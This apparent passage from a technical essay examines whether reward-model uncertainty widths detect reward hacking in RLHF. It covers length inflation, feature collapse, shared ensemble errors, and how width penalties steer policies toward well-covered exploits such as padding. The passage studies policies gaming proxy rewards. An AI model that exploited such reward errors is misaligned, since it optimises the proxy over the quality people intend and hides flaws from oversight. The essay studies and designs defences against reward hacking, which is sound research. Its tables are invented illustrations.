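This sets the head's weight along p to zero, because the score is φᵀe. The gap between concise and verbose answers shrank with no loss of accuracy. The same method reduced a bias against hedging, which had cut accuracy by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by expressing doubt. These biases therefore lie largely along single directions of the last-layer embedding, as in the example. The paper doesn't report widths, but the two responses in a pair nearly always differ in length, so the training pairs probably cover the length direction well.

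Policy training can move answers far along the length feature. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales rewards to discourage length reached comparable or better quality with 1,178 tokens, so the extra text did little for quality. If one unit of the length feature were about 230 tokens, that growth would equal the five-unit drift in the example.

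An experimenter can test for this kind of error with little compute by refitting the head on the stored embeddings, using a subset of pairs in which the longer response won half the time. In the example, this removes 2,000 of the 6,000 pairs that the longer response won. The weight on length falls from 0.4 to 0, so the long response's score falls by 2, while its width only rises from 0.050 to 0.056. A cleaner test uses a simulated gold reward. The experimenter adds a length bonus to the reward that generates the proxy's labels, leaves the gold reward unchanged, and checks whether the width is large for responses that exploit the bonus.

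### Embeddings that lose the difference

In the length example, the embedding records the feature but the head gives it the wrong weight. The embedding can also fail to record a feature that matters. Suppose a correct proof and a proof with one false step have gold rewards that differ by 3, but their embeddings differ by a vector of length 0.01. Since D is at least λI, the width of any difference v is at most ‖v‖/√λ, so with λ = 1 the width here is at most 0.01, whatever the preference data contain. The head would need a weight of 300 along that vector to reproduce the reward gap. With an ordinary weight, it scores the two proofs almost equally, and the error is close to 3. A small bonus for something else, such as confident wording, then determines which proof the policy learns to write.

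Researchers who study image classifiers call the extreme form of this "feature collapse". *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks trained together with a Gaussian process on their last-layer features. The training objective includes the penalty log |K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarities between training inputs. For two inputs with σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 if their features are unrelated and 0.21 if they coincide, so moving features together lowers the penalty. In a two-dimensional example, the network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and points far from the training data landed on top of the training points.

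They then tested whether uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, from photographs of house numbers. One uncertainty method had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance, although the classifier was 93.6% accurate. A network that had to roughly preserve distances between inputs reached 0.959. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

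The determinant penalty has no counterpart in the Bradley-Terry loss, but a more general cause of collapse could affect reward models. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network trained only to discriminate can discard much of its input if a few features, including spurious ones, suffice on the training data. Preference training is discriminative, so it does not train the network to preserve distinctions that never affected annotators' choices.

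A distance can also miss an unfamiliar input when the embedding does contain the difference. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 to detect CIFAR-10 images, which resemble the training data without belonging to it. The detection score was the squared Mahalanobis distance, a sum with one term for each direction of the embedding. The CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked normal in all the others. The terms from those other directions obscured the difference, and the AUROC was 75%. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data cancelled most of those terms and raised the AUROC to 81%.

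The same arithmetic applies to the width. If a drifted response lies 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and varies like an ordinary response in all the others, the drift adds 25 to its squared distance. In one dimension, the distance identifies such responses almost perfectly. In the 128 dimensions of InfoRM's bottleneck, the squared distance of an ordinary response already has a standard deviation of 16, and the AUROC falls to about 0.84. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 91 and the AUROC is about 0.58. The AUROC probably falls less with real embeddings, because they are less uniform and λ reduces the contribution of the directions with the least data.

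Further training does not reliably make the distance better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues studied a DNA sequence classifier whose test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the distance's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar sequences fell from 66% to 53%. However, fine-tuning a pretrained language model raised the AUROC from 75% to 98% on a set of customer queries. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) found that the plain distance still does poorly on unfamiliar images that resemble the training set.

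Results on language models are also mixed. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, note that distances computed from one embedding per response had done worse than trivial baselines at deciding which answers to withhold. Their method computes each token's distance, at every layer, from the tokens of answers known to be good, then trains a regression on these distances. It matched or beat the best existing methods across eleven datasets, but it needs answers already labelled for correctness. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 estimators, including Mahalanobis distances, on four benchmarks and three models. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the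 ranking of the estimators changed substantially with the task and the model.

Both papers study a language model's factual errors, not a reward model's scores. A weak link does not prove collapse, because a model can also answer a familiar kind of question wrongly. The earlier finding that outliers in an ordinary reward model often did not match GPT-4's hacking labels is ambiguous in the same way.

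*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) checks for feature collapse by comparing the feature densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the densities do not overlap, no collapse has occurred. Overlap is harder to interpret, since inputs with different features can have equal densities. For reward models, an experimenter could train a fresh linear classifier on the frozen last-layer embeddings of correct and incorrect solutions of similar length. If the classifier separates them and the reward head does not, the error comes from the head. If a classifier on a middle layer succeeds and one on the last layer fails, the last layer no longer contains the information. The DeBERTa model's chance-level scores on concise maths answers could have either cause.

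### Errors that every retrained model shares

Comparing several reward models may reveal errors that one model's width does not flag, but models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times for every task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

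The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed on optimized responses. On summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models had a mean held-out accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Given 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the Spearman correlation between models' rankings of the same responses also fell, especially for models with different pretraining seeds. Ensemble disagreement therefore rises as the policy drifts, and it can reveal some errors.

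Ensembles also improved the selected responses. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the average 3-billion-parameter model chose a response better than the SFT policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one of five pretraining seeds reached 90%. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it could make the same errors as the ensembles. Evaluation with a PaLM-2 model not trained on those data showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

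Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from the preference data. Every member of the pretraining ensemble rewarded these differences, so averaging did not prevent them.

- When the reward was helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, against about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data.

- Summaries trained on human preferences became twice as long and copied about twice as much text from the source.

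- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

The width would probably have been too small to flag the lists. The helpfulness reward models were trained on about 22,000 pairs. If 8% of responses contain a list, independently within each pair, about 3,200 pairs compare a response with a list to one without. If one embedding coordinate recorded whether a response contains a list, the width along it would be 1/√3,200, or 0.018. This is only an illustration, since nobody measured widths in these runs. The labels did not obviously favour lists, and the models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong way from similar data.

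Refitting only the reward head does not reveal such errors, because heads on one fixed embedding nearly agree in directions that the preference pairs cover well. In the length example, resampling the pairs moves the weight by only about 0.02 around 0.4. Five such heads would disagree by about 0.1 on a response that all of them overrate by 2. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly note that AdvPO's confidence region accounts for the finite number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in the pretrained representation. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads on a shared network, as one would expect if some errors come from the layers below the head.

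One argument for the width is that it grows with distance from the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure of ensembles partly to the policy moving far from that data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way. They call for methods that explicitly represent this shift.

However, the width also shrinks as the total number of pairs grows. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the uncertainty of a linear model on a finite set of features falls to zero everywhere as data accumulate, including where there are no data. Suppose the features are 1 and x, and the training data are spread evenly over x between −1 and 1. With n examples, the squared width at x = 10 is about 301/n, so the width is 0.55 with 1,000 examples and 0.017 with a million, although no example lies within 9 units of x = 10. These widths would be correct if the reward were linear in x.

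To expose shared errors, an experimenter needs a comparison that doesn't depend on the shared data. The experimenter could score the drifted responses with two reference models, one trained on the same preference pairs as the proxy and one with different pretraining and labels from different annotators. Responses that only the second model scores lower than the proxy does are candidates for shared errors, and the experimenter can compare their widths with those of the other responses. Because the second model has its own biases, people should also judge a sample of the candidates.

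### Selection by the penalty

Subtracting the width from the reward changes which errors the policy finds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. It gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means stronger optimization. We can apply this formula to an invented example with four responses, subtracting 4 times the width from each reward.

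| Response | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Width | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Padded | 1% | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Bizarre | 1% | 3.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Good but unusual | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.7 |

The padded response exploits a well-covered direction, and the bizarre response exploits an unfamiliar one. The next table gives the average width and error of the resulting policies.

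| β | Width, no penalty | Error, no penalty | Width, with penalty | Error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.78 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.96 | 0.07 | 1.64 |

Without the penalty, width and error rise together, but with it the error grows more than tenfold while the width hardly changes. The penalty still lowers the error in every row, but the width no longer indicates the error that remains. At β = 0.25, the padded response accounts for 1% of the error without the penalty and 94% with it.

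At a given β, the penalty multiplies each probability by exp(−4 × width/β) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Two responses of equal width therefore keep their relative odds, and the penalty does not favour the padded response over the ordinary one. It effectively rules out the bizarre response, so stronger optimization leads to the padded one. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the effect should be in a similar direction.

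AdvPO penalizes the average drift instead of single responses, but it has the same weakness. If the policy's average response is 5 units longer than the reference, the proxy reward rises by 2, while the penalty is b × 0.05, or at most 0.2 for the values of b that Zhang and colleagues tried. The error could therefore have grown while the widths in their AdvPO runs stayed stable, although the gold reward stayed high in those runs.

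The evidence for this kind of selection comes from a penalty on length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracted a multiple of the token count from the reward, and repeated each setting with four seeds. The strongest penalty shortened the average response to 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But the policy expressed more confidence (0.84, up from 0.80), its confidence predicted correctness less well (AUROC of 0.65, down from 0.72), and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, all of these stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. The reason is less certain, because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy even if the policy had not become more confident.

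Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy and give identical measurements on the fixed set. After optimization, the outcomes range from success to a lower true reward. Their theorem covers corrections for a named feature such as length, but a correlation between width and error has the same limitation, because it depends on the responses used to compute it and a penalty changes which responses the policy produces.

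An experiment on the width would train several policies against one proxy reward model, using a simulated gold reward to measure overestimation. One run would have no penalty, another would subtract the width from the proxy reward, and a control would subtract widths shuffled among the responses in each batch. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would record the share of total overestimation that comes from responses whose widths are normal for the SFT policy. If that share is much higher with the real penalty than in the other runs, the penalty has pushed the policy towards errors that the width misses. The experimenter would also track length, confidence and list formatting to see how the policy's responses changed. The experiment needs several seeds per setting and more than one penalty multiplier.

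Zhang and colleagues computed gold rewards and widths in their AdvPO runs, which is most of the necessary data, but they published the correlations only for plain PPO. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does not answer the question either, because it evaluates its distance penalty mainly by GPT-4's preferences.

### Lack of data and other causes of error

The width is meant to detect a lack of data, and biased labels need other remedies. Zhang and colleagues describe the width as uncertainty from an inaccurate reward head. They also cite experiments in which retraining only a network's final layer, on a small dataset without a spurious correlation, made the network much more robust to that correlation. Those experiments show that the way to fix a biased head is to retrain it on different data, and that a more careful count of the existing data would not have revealed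 the bias.

The reply is a weaker defence of the width as a general warning sign. The theorem is about the whole gap between proxy and gold reward, and Zhang and colleagues present the width as capturing that gap. A developer cannot tell from a small width during training whether the reward is accurate or the labels were biased in a direction with plenty of data. The reply also does not defend using the width as a penalty, because the penalty makes errors with small widths a larger share of those that remain.

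Developers have other remedies for biased labels. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the training pairs by length and adds a term proportional to length to the reward model's loss, so that the rest of the score can reflect quality. InfoRM's bottleneck is meant to discard features like length during training. None of these methods is guaranteed to remove the bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of the methods compared still left a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length, though some of that correlation may be legitimate because longer answers are sometimes better.

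A correction can also appear to work when it is judged by the wrong statistic. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published calibration method that reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across responses pooled from all prompts. Within single prompts, however, the method left all four of the strongest reward models with negative correlations, three of them larger in absolute value than before. Best-of-n sampling compares responses to one prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects which response it selects.

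Correcting the embedding can even create an error with zero width. Suppose longer answers really are slightly better, with a true weight of 0.1 on length, but the head learned 0.4. Removing the length direction reduces the error on the five-unit difference from an overestimate of 1.5 to an underestimate of 0.5. The width computed from the corrected embeddings is exactly zero, because they no longer differ. The original embeddings give a width of 0.05, which is also too small to flag the error, so the correction has to be checked against gold rewards on the policy's own responses.
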